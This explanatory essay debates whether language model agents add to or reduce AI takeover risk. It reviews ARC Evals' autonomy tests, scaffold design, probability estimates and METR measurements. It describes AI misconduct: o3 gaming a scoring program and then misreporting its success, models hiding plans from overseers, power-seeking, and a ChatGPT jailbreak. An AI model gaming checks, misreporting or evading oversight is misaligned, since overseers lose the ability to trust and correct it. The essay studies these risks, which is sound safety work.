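# Do language model agents create new catastrophic risks, and should they be explored sooner or delayed?

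## What the question is and where it comes from

A language model agent is a system that calls a language model repeatedly, with tools and a memory, to pursue a goal over many steps. Researchers who study AI takeover, meaning AI systems gaining control that humans cannot win back, disagree about how such agents affect that risk. Some think agents make takeover less likely, while others think agents still pose the existing risk. Agents may also create dangers that no one has accounted for. Paul Christiano raised this possibility in a footnote to his essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (31 July 2023). He then headed the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

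### The footnote

In the footnote, Christiano wrote that agents could conceivably pose new risks as large as those in existing threat models, or larger. A threat model is an explicit causal account of how a harm would come about. To the extent that agents do pose such risks, he would be even keener to explore agents sooner. He would also be even more sceptical of buying time (slowing AI development so that safety research or policy can advance first) if that time went to the alignment research of the day. He called that research "apparently-misguided" in this scenario.

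The conclusion looks backwards, because many people who suspect an unknown hazard would want to slow down. Christiano did not explain how he reached it. Presumably he reasoned that researchers in 2023 were studying different dangers from the ones agents would bring, so more years of the same research would leave the real danger untouched, and that people can learn how agents fail only by building and watching them. This argument works only if exploration reveals the danger before it causes the harm, research on other systems transfers badly to agents, and the extra time from a slowdown goes to that research rather than to legislation or the study of agents themselves.

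The size of the new risk also matters. If it equals the old risk and the two add, half of the total danger is still the kind that alignment research in 2023 aimed to reduce, so that research keeps its value but covers a smaller share of the problem. "Misguided" fits better if agents also reduce the old risk, as Christiano argues in the body of the essay, because people can follow the steps agents take. He gave no example of the new risk, and "conceivable" is a weak word. He was saying what he would want if agents turned out to be dangerous in a new way, without predicting that they would.

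### Why Christiano wrote it

A practical decision about publishing prompted the question. Beth Barnes ran ARC Evals, a project within ARC, and Christiano advised it, according to an early web page of METR, the separate non-profit it later became. ARC Evals tested language models for dangerous abilities and partnered with OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2023 it was preparing its first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). The team had built agents from existing language models and given them 12 tasks, from searching Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign, to learn how close they were to earning money, obtaining computing power and copying themselves. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

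The team asked Christiano to set out his views in public, and he spoke only for himself. He wanted the team to publish freely, including the tasks, the scores, accounts of what the agents did well and badly, and even small design improvements that were hard to separate from the results. He granted that it might look suspicious for every consideration in his essay to support the same conclusion, but replied that he had backed the project because he already believed these things.

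The report came out the next day with less in it than he would have liked. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* explains that the team had removed complete transcripts and the more detailed accounts of its agents' strengths and weaknesses. The team's best guess was that publishing more would have lowered risk on balance, but some people who reviewed a draft had significant concerns, and without a consensus the team preferred caution. It later relented in part, and a January 2024 version of the report includes prompts and links to transcripts. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes how an outside programmer wrote a new agent and reproduced results from the report, so the redactions evidently did little to stop others from repeating the work, at least with agents this simple.

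### How an agent works

A language model agent keeps working after the point where a chatbot would answer and stop. It can do this because of its scaffold, the program around the language model that feeds it prompts, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* gives the example of an agent whose job is to plan a summer holiday.

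The scaffold puts that goal into a prompt, together with a list of the available tools and any notes it has on the user, such as a preference for window seats and a peanut allergy. The model replies with a plan (flights first, then a hotel with a pool, then restaurants) and a first action, such as searching for flights on a certain date. A language model only produces text, so the scaffold makes the tool call by extracting the command from the reply and sending it to the airline's website. The website's answer, called the observation, is that the best flight is full. The scaffold adds this to the record and calls the model again with the longer prompt, and the model tries another airline. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has booked the trip or the scaffold stops it. Memory matters because the model itself retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold must put anything the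 model needs to know at step forty back into the prompt.

The ARC Evals agents ran on the same kind of cycle, but their tools were a web browser and shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer.

Developers can improve such a system by changing the scaffold or the model. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) describes work on the scaffold, which it calls the harness. It represents an agent working on a task *x* as *h*(*x*; *M*, *T*), where *M* is the language model, *T* is the set of tools and *h* is the harness. The harness determines how the agent calls the model and the tools, how it tracks its progress, what it does after an error and when it stops. The experimenters keep *M* and *T* fixed and change only *h*. They start with a bare harness that contains no complete strategy, revise its code based on experience with training tasks, and use a separate set of tasks to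 decide which revisions to accept. Any resulting improvements are in program code that a person can read.

End-to-end training changes the model instead. Developers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, based on whether whole tasks succeed, without prescribing the steps. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a technical report on one of Nvidia's models, describes a training run in which the model tries to fix software problems. It uses a scaffold called OpenHands to locate the defect, propose a patch and run the tests. Each batch contains 64 attempts at each of 16 problems, or 1,024 in all. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely, whatever those steps were.

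Imitation lies somewhere between the two. The weights change, but the model learns to copy demonstrations and is not rewarded for results. As late as October 2025, *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) described most language agents as trained by imitation. It called large-scale reinforcement learning for agents (training by trial, error and reward) immature, partly because agents lacked reliable simulators to practise in. A few months later, *Endless Terminals* (2026) provided some of that practice material by automatically generating computer-terminal tasks, each with a test that checks the end state.

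The phrase "language model agent" doesn't specify where the agent's skill comes from. One system can have both a readable scaffold and a model whose habits come from training on outcomes, as in the Nvidia case. After a commenter objected that developers would soon train agents end to end, Christiano revised his essay to stress that its argument concerned better scaffolds and that he was not recommending better methods of optimising agents as a whole.

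Agents have improved a lot since those 12 tasks. METR rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report in The Information, gives about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Models' judgement lags behind. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*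 (Newsroom America, 2026).

### The takeover stories of 2023

The "existing threat models" in the footnote begin with very large-scale training. Christiano attributed the existing concern about takeover mainly to scaling up black-box optimisation, in which developers train a model intensively to get a high score and nobody can understand the internal workings that result. The threat models describe two ways this could lead to takeover.

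One is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. A weak model might edit a failing test so that it passes. For a far stronger model with the same habit, the surest way to get a high score might be to take control of the system that records the score and keep people from correcting it.

The other is deceptive alignment, in which training produces a model that pursues a different goal and behaves well because it expects good behaviour to serve that goal. Developers can then learn very little from its good marks about what it will do once it can act freely. Either way, the model ends up seeking power, because money, computing power and freedom from shutdown help with almost any goal. ARC Evals' choice of tasks makes sense given this, since an agent that can earn money, rent computers and copy itself has much of what the last stage of a takeover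 would require. In 2023 the team judged its agents too weak to hide their actions effectively from a supervisor.

A novel risk, in the footnote's sense, is a danger that arises in a way these accounts don't describe. By this demanding standard, if training on outcomes teaches an agent to grab computing power because doing so raises its score, the risk isn't novel, even though the product is. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to invent modern neural networks, told Scientific American that he sees a clear path from agents that are good at planning to a loss of human control. Whether this counts as novel depends on where the harmful plan comes from. If training put a hidden goal into the model, the accounts of 2023 already cover it. They explain much less if the trouble starts in the loop itself, for example in a note the agent stored earlier or a message from another agent.

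### What "exploring" can mean

Christiano did not define "exploring" in the footnote, and the word can refer to activities with very different risks. The rest of his essay shows his position on each activity.

| Activity | What it involves | Christiano's position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring agents | Running them on test tasks under supervision | In favour |
| Publishing the results | Releasing tasks, scores, transcripts and accounts of strengths and weaknesses | In favour, even at the price of some acceleration |
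| Improving scaffolds | Writing better prompts, tools, memory and ways of dividing up a task | Ambivalent, with a tentative guess that the effect is good |
| Releasing agents | Putting them into the hands of customers or the public | Made no case for it, and counted faster investment in deployment as a cost |

Measurement already had wide support. Two months before the essay, Christiano coauthored *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) with researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several universities. They argued that developers must be able to identify dangerous capabilities, such as offensive hacking and strong manipulation skills.

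He was more guarded about scaffolds than the footnote alone suggests, and reading it as support for building better agents faster goes beyond what he wrote. He strongly discouraged speeding up progress on agents as a way to improve safety, because researchers who wanted more capable systems would look for the same improvements anyway, so a safety researcher's effort would add little. Still, even the most cautious exploration requires some work on scaffolds, because nobody can measure an agent that hasn't been built.

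One of these activities can also lead to another, as ARC Evals learned early. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a safety document released with the model, described the team's tests. Toran Bruce Richards told ARC Evals that this description inspired him to create Auto-GPT, a freely available program that gives a language model a goal and lets it work through the steps. A published account of a measurement had thus helped bring about a new scaffold and its public release. The team thought it likely that something similar would have appeared soon anyway, and noted that LangChain, another toolkit for building on language models, had developed independently. But it conceded that its work might advance the capabilities of agents, and that this possibility was "not merely hypothetical". It also appointed an oversight committee, which METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* describes as unable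 to bind the organisation but fully free to criticise it in public.

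## The view that language model agents lower the risk of takeover

Christiano claims in his essay that language model agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, and he qualifies this claim in a footnote. He was comparing two ways to reach the same level of ability, training a larger model or putting a smaller model inside a better scaffold, and he expected less danger the more developers relied on scaffolds.

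### Christiano's reasons

Christiano argued from the way an agent chooses its actions. When a program such as Auto-GPT receives a goal, the model inside it proposes each step by predicting what a person who understood the goal would rate highly. Suppose the goal is to raise a shop's sales. A system that learns by trial and error to maximise the sales figure might learn to forge orders, because that raises the figure. An agent that proposes one sensible step after another isn't trained to maximise that figure, and Christiano thought that even the models of 2023 would avoid a plan that people found unacceptable. It seemed to him that agents could become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking.

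A better scaffold also lets a weaker model do the same work. Christiano linked deceptive alignment to the complexity of the model trained as a single unit, presumably because a model must be quite capable before it can hold a hidden goal, recognise that it is in training and behave accordingly. If a model too simple for this can still help with alignment research, or show governments that they need to act, people get these benefits before they face the risk of deceptive alignment. However, this argument assumes that the agent's ability stays fixed. In practice it doesn't, because a company with a better scaffold can keep its largest model and sell a more capable agent. Christiano partly accepted this, since he expected progress on agents to draw more investment into AI as a whole.

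The parts of an agent communicate in natural language, so when a scaffold divides a task, a person can read what each part received and returned. This makes it easier to tell what the whole system is doing and why. It also gives overseers more places to intervene, for instance by rewriting a subtask, deleting a note or inserting a check between a plan and its execution.

Christiano also had a longer-term hope, which he had held for about seven years. A model often gives a better answer when it works through a problem in written steps than when it answers at once. Developers can train the model to produce the better answer directly, let the improved model work through harder problems, and repeat. In the discussion below his essay, he explained that an overseer would reward each action for looking sensible, perhaps after reading a justification, and not for its results. A forged order would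 then get no reward, however much it raised sales. He thought this was about as safe as training by imitation and more likely to keep up with other methods, though he saw a good chance that it would fall behind too.

### Where an agent's drive comes from

Some writers on AI strategy judge an agent's safety mainly by the source of its agency, meaning its tendency to form plans and carry them out. A bare language model predicts text and pursues no particular goal, but an agent built on one could get its agency in several ways. The model might be imitating a purposeful person from its training text. Fine-tuning, which is further training of the model, might have selected for agency because agency improves results. Or the scaffold might supply it by stating a goal and asking for plans.

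These writers consider agency from a scaffold much safer than agency from fine-tuning. When fine-tuning selects for results, developers don't know what goals it has produced. With a scaffold, they can read the system's deliberations and edit its goals, because both are text.

They advise fine-tuning models to answer individual questions honestly and helpfully, and advise against training them to succeed at large tasks in the outside world. They also warn that if a computer searches through thousands of scaffolds for the one that scores best on a fixed set of tasks, the winner may have parts that pass each other messages whose meanings nobody wrote down. The harness experiments described earlier come fairly close to this, though they still produce readable code.

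Most agents mix these sources. Even a small amount of hidden agency can make all of the readable text less trustworthy, because a model that picked up its own aims in fine-tuning may have a reason to write misleading notes.

### Three problems that plain instructions might solve

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the most detailed defence of this view in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). Their main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues placed in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The scaffold records the agent's observations as sentences, then has a language model rate the importance of these memories, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local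 election and spends the day canvassing, and by evening the whole town is discussing his chances.

In such an agent, stored sentences function as beliefs, desires and plans. People can therefore predict its behaviour from its beliefs and desires, much as they predict one another's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini stress that their argument doesn't require the agent to have a real mind. They claim this design removes or reduces three obstacles to alignment.

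**Reward misspecification** is their term for reward hacking. It arises because the developers of a conventionally trained system must express its goal as a mathematical function. In 2017, Popov and colleagues tried to train a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system learned to flip the red brick over, which raised the underside without stacking anything. The user of a language model agent doesn't need to write such a function and can ask in English for the red bricks to go on top of the blue ones. The model has learned enough common sense from human writing to work out that flipping a brick doesn't achieve this.

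**Goal misgeneralisation** can occur even when the reward is right. The system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in other settings. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to open chests with keys in an environment with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to one with many keys and few chests, it went on collecting keys for their own sake. This matters for takeover because a system might likewise come to seek power for its own sake. If the user tells a language model agent to open the chests and mentions that keys open them, it should collect only the keys it needs. One early reader of the paper gave GPT-4 the puzzle, and it produced a plan of that kind.

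Langosco's team also trained a system to find a yellow diagonal line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It tended to choose the gem. Its training hadn't specified whether colour or shape mattered, but a user can tell a language model agent which one does.

**Uninterpretability** means that people cannot tell why a system does what it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare agents to people, whose conduct we explain by their reasons although their neurons are also opaque. An overseer can read an agent's goal and plan in its memory, even though nobody can follow the computation that wrote them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim that agents make neural networks any easier to understand.

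The argument about Lego bricks and keys is plausible but largely untested, since the paper contains no trials of language model agents on either task. GPT-4's answer to the key puzzle shows that a model can work out the right plan, but not that an agent will stick to it over hundreds of steps. Plain instructions may remove reward misspecification and misgeneralisation from the agent's task, but the model that interprets the instructions can still have both problems, as the paper's own examples show. One example of reward misspecification is language models that learned from human ratings to tailor their answers to what users seemed to believe. One example of misgeneralisation is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that explained how to steal without getting caught.

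Unfamiliar situations are harder still. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an agent mining the seabed, out of contact with its overseers, when it meets an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They concede a real danger that the agent would keep mining. They reply that a human might do the same, and that the agent would at least leave a readable record of its reasons.

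### Could the model hide something from its own scaffold?

Readable memory protects people only if the text means what it appears to mean. A reader of the paper imagined a scaffold that stores the opposite of every task and reverses it on retrieval, so that anyone reading the memory would be misled. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that whoever knows the scaffold can work out the translation. Their answer addresses a trick in the program, which people wrote and can inspect. It helps less if the model itself uses harmless-looking phrases with a hidden meaning, because nobody can work out that meaning by inspecting the model's weights.

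To examine the more serious version of the worry, they imagine a future model, GPT-10, that has developed its own goals. Someone asks an agent that runs on GPT-10 to organise a Valentine's Day party, and the model writes a plan that secretly serves those goals. They consider this unlikely for two reasons. First, nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, so it has no motive to mislead and doesn't know how its answers would affect the agent's actions. Second, its weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term plan only by writing the plan into the agent's memory, where people would see it.

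Another reader disputed both reasons. A long prompt full of earlier attempts, each in the model's own style and with a note on why it failed, makes it fairly obvious that a program is calling the model in a loop. The model also doesn't need to store its plan if it can work out the same plan again at each call. It only has to leave visible notes that will prompt the same reasoning next time.

The objection about motive looks decisive for agents as developers now build them. The scaffold lists the available tools in the prompt, so the model can more or less tell that it is running an agent. Nvidia also trains its model inside such a scaffold. It is more speculative that a model could rebuild a secret plan at each call, and having to do so would at least make deception harder.

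Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also propose safeguards that don't depend on the model's ignorance. A weaker and more trusted model could grade every plan for danger and block any that it rates too dangerous. The scaffold could require ten copies of the model to recommend the same plan before it acts. Developers could also keep the reasoning at the level of GPT-4 and improve only the memory and tools around it, which may be the safest path to very capable AI. They have not done this, and the large gains METR measured came with much newer models than GPT-4.

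### The arithmetic

To estimate how much this matters, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use a framework that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. It breaks the path to catastrophe into steps and gives each a probability, given that the earlier ones have happened. They start from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and use the last four of Carlsmith's steps. By AGI they mean an agent that can form and effectively pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. An existential catastrophe, in the final row, is one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

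| Step, given AGI and the steps above it | Carlsmith | Strong revision | Modest revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that perform similarly | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| That loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
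| **All four together** | **about 10%** | **about 0.05%** | **about 1.9%** |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.0988, or about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judge that language model agents make it "very substantially" less likely that safe systems are much harder to build, because users can state goals and prohibitions in plain words. They also think agents make power-seeking very substantially less likely to grow out of control, because overseers can read an agent's plans and stop it. They think agents moderately reduce the chance that some input sets off power-seeking.

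In the strong revision, "very substantially" means a tenfold cut and "moderate" means a cut of a half, so the risk falls by a factor of 10 × 2 × 10, or 200. In the modest revision, the same terms mean cuts of a half and a quarter, and the risk falls by a factor of only about 5. The paper's headline claim is a reduction of roughly one order of magnitude, or a factor of 10, which is much closer to the modest revision. To reach that figure with the moderate cut kept at a quarter, the two larger cuts would each have to be a little under two thirds.

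Those two cuts account for a factor of 100 out of the 200 in the strong revision and a factor of 4 out of the 5 or so in the modest one. Both assume that an agent's text reliably shows what it will do, so one failure could remove both, even though multiplying them makes them look like separate safeguards. If overseers couldn't detect dangerous plans, the probability of escalation would return to 0.4. The strong revision would then give 0.5%, and the modest one about 3.7%, which is less than a threefold improvement on Carlsmith. If the text also misled people about the agent's goals, most of the remaining improvement would disappear too.

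The strong revision also requires great confidence about which systems people will build. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say their figures already allow for the chance that AGI takes another form. Suppose any other form keeps Carlsmith's risk of 10%. Even if language model agents carry no risk, the strong revision's overall risk of 0.05% then requires the chance of another form to be at most 1 in 200. That chance could be as high as 1 in 10 for a tenfold reduction in risk, and almost 1 in 5 for the modest revision. AI design was too unsettled in 2023 for the strong revision to be credible as an overall estimate. The modest one could be right if readable agents work as the paper describes and most developers choose them.

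### Whether developers would choose readable agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected developers to choose language model agents. They considered these agents more capable and easier to use than their rivals, and they thought governments, companies and consumers would all prefer systems that can explain themselves. But they recognized that the agents might do badly at tasks that require know-how or experimentation, in which case money would move to reinforcement learning. To address this, they suggested a hybrid in which a readable planner directs modules trained for narrow skills. They did not recommend making agents more capable for its own sake, and they accepted that building no agents at all might be safer. They advised that money already going into AI capabilities should go to this kind of system.

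A reader of the paper asked how well an agent could compete if its beliefs and desires existed only as text, given that human strategists rely on a great deal that they never write down. The reader also asked what happens when the world changes and the model lacks a concept it needs. If the agent has to wait for people to invent the concept, write about it and retrain the model, a rival that learns directly from experience will overtake it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that human thought may have a language-like structure too, and that an agent could attach probabilities to its written beliefs. They thought new concepts appear slowly enough for retraining to keep pace. They found it harder to say how an agent would keep up with new facts, but suggested that it might do so by browsing the web.

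The same reader asked what would follow if everything went as they hoped, and suggested that one possible outcome was a conflict in which humans and language model agents opposed the successors of other kinds of AI. Readable agents would then be allies, but the other systems would still be dangerous.

The commenter who expected end-to-end training also told Christiano that dividing tasks into readable pieces hardly improved performance in 2023, and that Auto-GPT didn't really work. Christiano replied that written reasoning and the use of human tools already mattered a lot, and that he expected their advantage over immediate answers to grow. He was less sure about dividing tasks more elaborately, and gave a 50% chance that splitting a problem among parts that each see only a piece of it would obviously help, by as much as written reasoning does.

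Many of the most capable AI products of 2026 are language model agents in the broad sense that they call a language model in a loop with tools, much as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predicted. But developers also train these models end to end, and the safety argument was strongest for agents whose models had not had that training.

### If agents are easy to align, are they easy to misuse?

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts for the sake of argument that these agents are easy to align, but argues that if people can readily give an AI system good goals in plain English, they can just as readily give it terrible ones. Terrorists, criminal gangs and hostile governments would then find it easier to build systems that do what they want, and Yum thinks this probably makes the strategy harmful overall.

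Yum supports that last step by comparing good uses of well-aligned AI, such as better cancer diagnosis and wider access to education, with bad ones, such as new biological weapons and mass surveillance. Yum gives the bad uses more weight because some, such as an engineered pandemic, could be irreversible, while no benefit lasts forever. Yum adds that medical software must wait for regulatory approval while criminals don't, and that causing harm is easier than sustaining a benefit. Yum doubts that restricting access or building refusals into models would work for long, since thieves can steal software and users can persuade models to comply. Yum describes a reporter who asked ChatGPT for a phishing email. It refused, but she then got it to write a convincing technical-support message urging her editor to install an update.

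Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that Yum makes the wrong comparison. Most of the uses Yum lists, good and bad, would arrive with better AI whether or not anyone solved alignment, so the comparison should be between each use with and without easier alignment. Yum's list of bad outcomes also omits the catastrophe that the strategy is meant to prevent, a powerful system escaping human control. Yum argues that the errors of misaligned systems are often harmless, such as a mistranslated name or a virtual assistant's unhelpful remarks about cheese. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear a takeover are thinking of systems that pursue the wrong goal competently, and that a clumsy translator's errors are little evidence of how those systems would behave.

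Kirk-Giannini has the better argument on method. The strong and modest revisions described earlier lower takeover risk by between 8 and 10 percentage points. If a catastrophe through misuse would be as bad as a takeover, the strategy would do net harm only if easier alignment made such a catastrophe more likely by at least that much. Yum doesn't try to show this. However, the threshold is lower if the reduction in takeover risk is smaller than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini believe. Yum also points out that people with bad intentions may act as soon as they believe that alignment is easy, so if agents only look easy to control, misuse could increase without any fall in takeover risk.

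None of this counts against the narrower claim that readable agents make takeover less likely. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set misuse aside from the start, and Yum grants their point about alignment. Yum concludes that risks from malicious users and risks from the systems themselves need different remedies, not that people should avoid agents altogether.

### Do such agents level off near human ability?

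In 2025, a writer who had long regarded loss of control as the main danger from AI published a separate argument for the hopeful view online. The writer had become less afraid of agents built on language models because their intelligence seemed to level off at about that of a smart human. Such agents, the writer argued, could not invent a decisive new technology in secret and use it to seize power. They would also struggle to improve themselves. A scaffold can be rewritten quickly, but training a new model takes weeks or months and a great deal of computing power, so people would have to agree to it. The writer still feared a takeover by some other kind of AI without these limits.

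We might expect a ceiling on language models' abilities because they learn from human writing. As a model gets better at predicting that writing, its abilities get closer to those of the people who wrote it, so this kind of training should help less as the model approaches the best of them. But even writers who take this reasoning seriously expect only a slowdown, because there are other ways to improve. Developers can train a model on tasks with a clear test of success, such as winning at chess, where human performance doesn't limit the score. They can also give it far more time to think than any person has, and then train the next model on the results. The training text also includes the output of computer programs, which a model can predict well only by doing some things better than people can.

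Results from 2026 give little support for the ceiling. If agents were levelling off, the length of the tasks they can complete should be growing more slowly, but METR's measurements kept rising fast through the year. METR measures a task's length by the time people need to do it, so a high score shows that an agent can do a great deal of what people do, but not that it surpasses the best of them. The poor quality of the evaluations that models designed for METR also suggests that the models' judgement still falls short of an expert's. The ceiling may hold for a while in work that depends on judgement and is hard to score, but it now looks doubtful as a general limit on such agents.

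Even a firm ceiling at human ability would offer less protection than it seems to. One agent as capable as a smart human could not overpower a government, but a company can run many thousands of copies at once, at speeds no human worker can reach. The need for human consent to new training runs is also a weak barrier, because AI companies want better models and will approve the runs themselves. Training agents on whether they succeed could take them past human ability, and it also gives them goals nobody wrote down.

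## The view that trained agents bring back the old danger

Christiano's case for agents assumes that developers will build them from small, readable steps. The commenter habryka expected end-to-end training instead and thought it was the fastest way to get good agents. The results would still be language model agents, but nothing would keep their work readable. On this view, agents pose the danger that people worried about takeover already had in mind in 2023.

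### The exchange below the essay

habryka argued that even the models of 2023 did not fit Christiano's description. He thought that further training on human ratings had left them with a messy mixture of aims, including a tendency to flatter users. This training also favoured short answers, which encouraged models to plan internally rather than in writing. To get agents that could plan far ahead, developers would probably train them in complicated, game-like environments, which he considered one of the worst ways to develop AI if people hoped to align it. He rejected the claim that better agents improve safety, but he accepted much of Christiano's advice on publishing because he thought that sharing information about what models can do was good overall.

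Christiano replied that models had learned to reason in writing almost entirely by copying how people reason, and that reinforcement learning had not taught them new strategies. He guessed that training on whole tasks would add little. That didn't match habryka's experience with Codex, OpenAI's programming model, which produced a whole solution at once, faster than he could type, and in a way that seemed alien to him as a programmer.

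Another commenter defended scaffolds with the example of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code. Its builders had shown that several parts of its scaffold improved its play. The commenter also argued that end-to-end training is expensive, so for many tasks somebody would build a passable scaffold first. habryka accepted the example but suspected that a company like OpenAI would solve the same problem with a lot of reinforcement learning and a thin scaffold that hardly mattered.

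The two men made forecasts that later evidence can test. In the table, written reasoning is "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

| Question | Christiano in 2023 | habryka in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How much does end-to-end training improve agents? | Marginally at most | A great deal |
| Does written reasoning keep its advantage over immediate answers? | Yes, and the advantage grows | No, models come to do the same work internally |
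| Does written reasoning stay faithful? | Less and less, for questions of any given difficulty | Less and less, as models improve |
| How do trained agents work? | In steps that at least look comprehensible, using human tools | Less readably, for example in the code they write |
| When does serious reward hacking appear? | Possibly not until agents are as useful as people | No forecast |

They nearly agreed about faithfulness. Christiano expected that a better model would answer questions that used to be hard without needing written steps, so people would learn less from whatever it wrote down for them. But he also expected people to move on to harder questions, where the model would still need its written steps. They mainly disagreed about whether internal reasoning would replace written steps on the hardest questions too.

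### Why the danger would be familiar

AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) gives a reason to expect the old danger from AIs that optimise for a result rather than copy people. Early writers on AI risk treated a future AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, most of which would be bad for people. Language models didn't fit that picture because they learned to imitate human text, and in conversation their goals seem roughly human.

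Reasoning models start out as language models of this kind. A second phase of training then rewards long chains of reasoning that end in correct answers, in subjects such as mathematics where a computer can check the result. AI Frontiers compares this with the training of AlphaZero, a system that mastered board games with strategies that people sometimes could not understand. If imitation made the first language models human-like, optimising for correct answers may make their successors less so. The comparison is suggestive, but a similar training method doesn't prove that a model's goals will drift.

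If habryka was right, the condition in Christiano's footnote isn't met. Researchers had studied reward hacking and deceptive alignment for years, so alignment research would address the right problems, and more time for it would be useful. The agents would be dangerous, but their novelty would be no reason to explore them sooner.

### Do agents need alignment work of their own?

On an intermediate view, the danger is mostly familiar, but turning a model into an agent adds problems that work on models misses. In *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?*, Seth Herd (2025) gave a roughly 60% chance that agents built from language models would be the route to AGI capable of taking over. He had left a conference surprised that most alignment researchers weren't explicitly focused on such agents. He could think of two explanations, that they might expect another kind of AI to get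 there first or that they might believe aligning the model would mostly align the agent.

One person who replied to Herd doubted the first explanation and asked what the other kind of AI would look like. SIMA, an agent that learned mainly from video, still had to understand instructions in ordinary language. AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, had started from a language model, and its goals were confined to its formal problems. Herd answered that his question was mainly about the second explanation.

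Herd's concern comes from how an agent works. The language model generates what he calls thoughts, while memory, planning routines and stored prompts direct and change them, with effects that can be orderly or chaotic. A model that behaves well when it answers one question might therefore behave differently when its own earlier output is repeatedly fed back into it. Herd also expected agents to get better at slow, deliberate problem-solving, and they might then work out how to stop people from interfering with their plans.

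According to another reply, researchers had neglected agents because they tend to study what older theory predicted or what already exists. Capable agents were neither, so attention would shift in about a year. Herd worried that a year might be a fifth to a third of the time left, although he conceded that much of the work on models would also help with agents.

If Herd is right that much of the danger comes from the assembly, that supports a premise in Christiano's footnote, that research on other systems transfers badly to agents. Some evidence supports a weaker version of that premise. METR (2026), reporting on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, believes that how often an agent cheats depends partly on the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of its task. Testing a model outside its scaffold could therefore give the wrong rate of cheating. But the model seems to have learned to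 cheat in training, as we would expect if habryka is right.

### What happened to training

As habryka expected, developers began releasing reasoning models trained on checkable answers in late 2024, and they extended the method to agents, as in the Nvidia training run described earlier.

It is harder to say how much this training added. A clean test would compare the same model in the same scaffold before and after the training. The rising task lengths that METR has measured don't isolate its effect, because newer models also differ in size, data and scaffolding. But companies are unlikely to have built a whole generation of models around a method that helped only marginally, so Christiano's forecast was probably wrong, though it is unclear by how much.

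He was more accurate about written reasoning. The new training made models write more before answering, and much of its benefit seems to come through that writing. A later commenter on the 2023 exchange pointed to experiments in which the advantage of written reasoning over immediate answers had widened, and to others in which tools helped larger models more.

The same commenter thought that habryka's forecast of internal reasoning had largely failed. Experiments showed that language models could not reliably combine even two facts without writing anything down, and making the models larger barely helped. habryka replied that models forced to answer difficult problems with their very next word still get most of them right, so they must be reasoning internally, and that they need to write only at the limit of what they can do. These claims are compatible, because models may do a lot of reasoning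 silently on familiar kinds of problem and still need to write when they have to put together something new.

### Agents that cheat knowingly

By 2025 researchers had observed serious reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on tasks in software and AI research. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a small program run faster. It wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring program had stored, and that also disrupted the timing of the run. As a result, its program appeared correct and almost infinitely fast.

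o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, HCAST, and in 39 of 128 runs, or 30%, on another, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task it cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, though those tasks may also have been harder and used different scaffolds. The true rates may be higher on both sets, because when METR compared its two ways of finding cheats on another model's runs, each missed cases that the other caught.

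Earlier systems that cheated could not tell what people wanted. One well-known example, a boat-racing program, had no information about what the objects in its game represented. o3 could often tell what its users wanted. After it planned the cheat with the stored answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it claimed that it had done what the user wanted.

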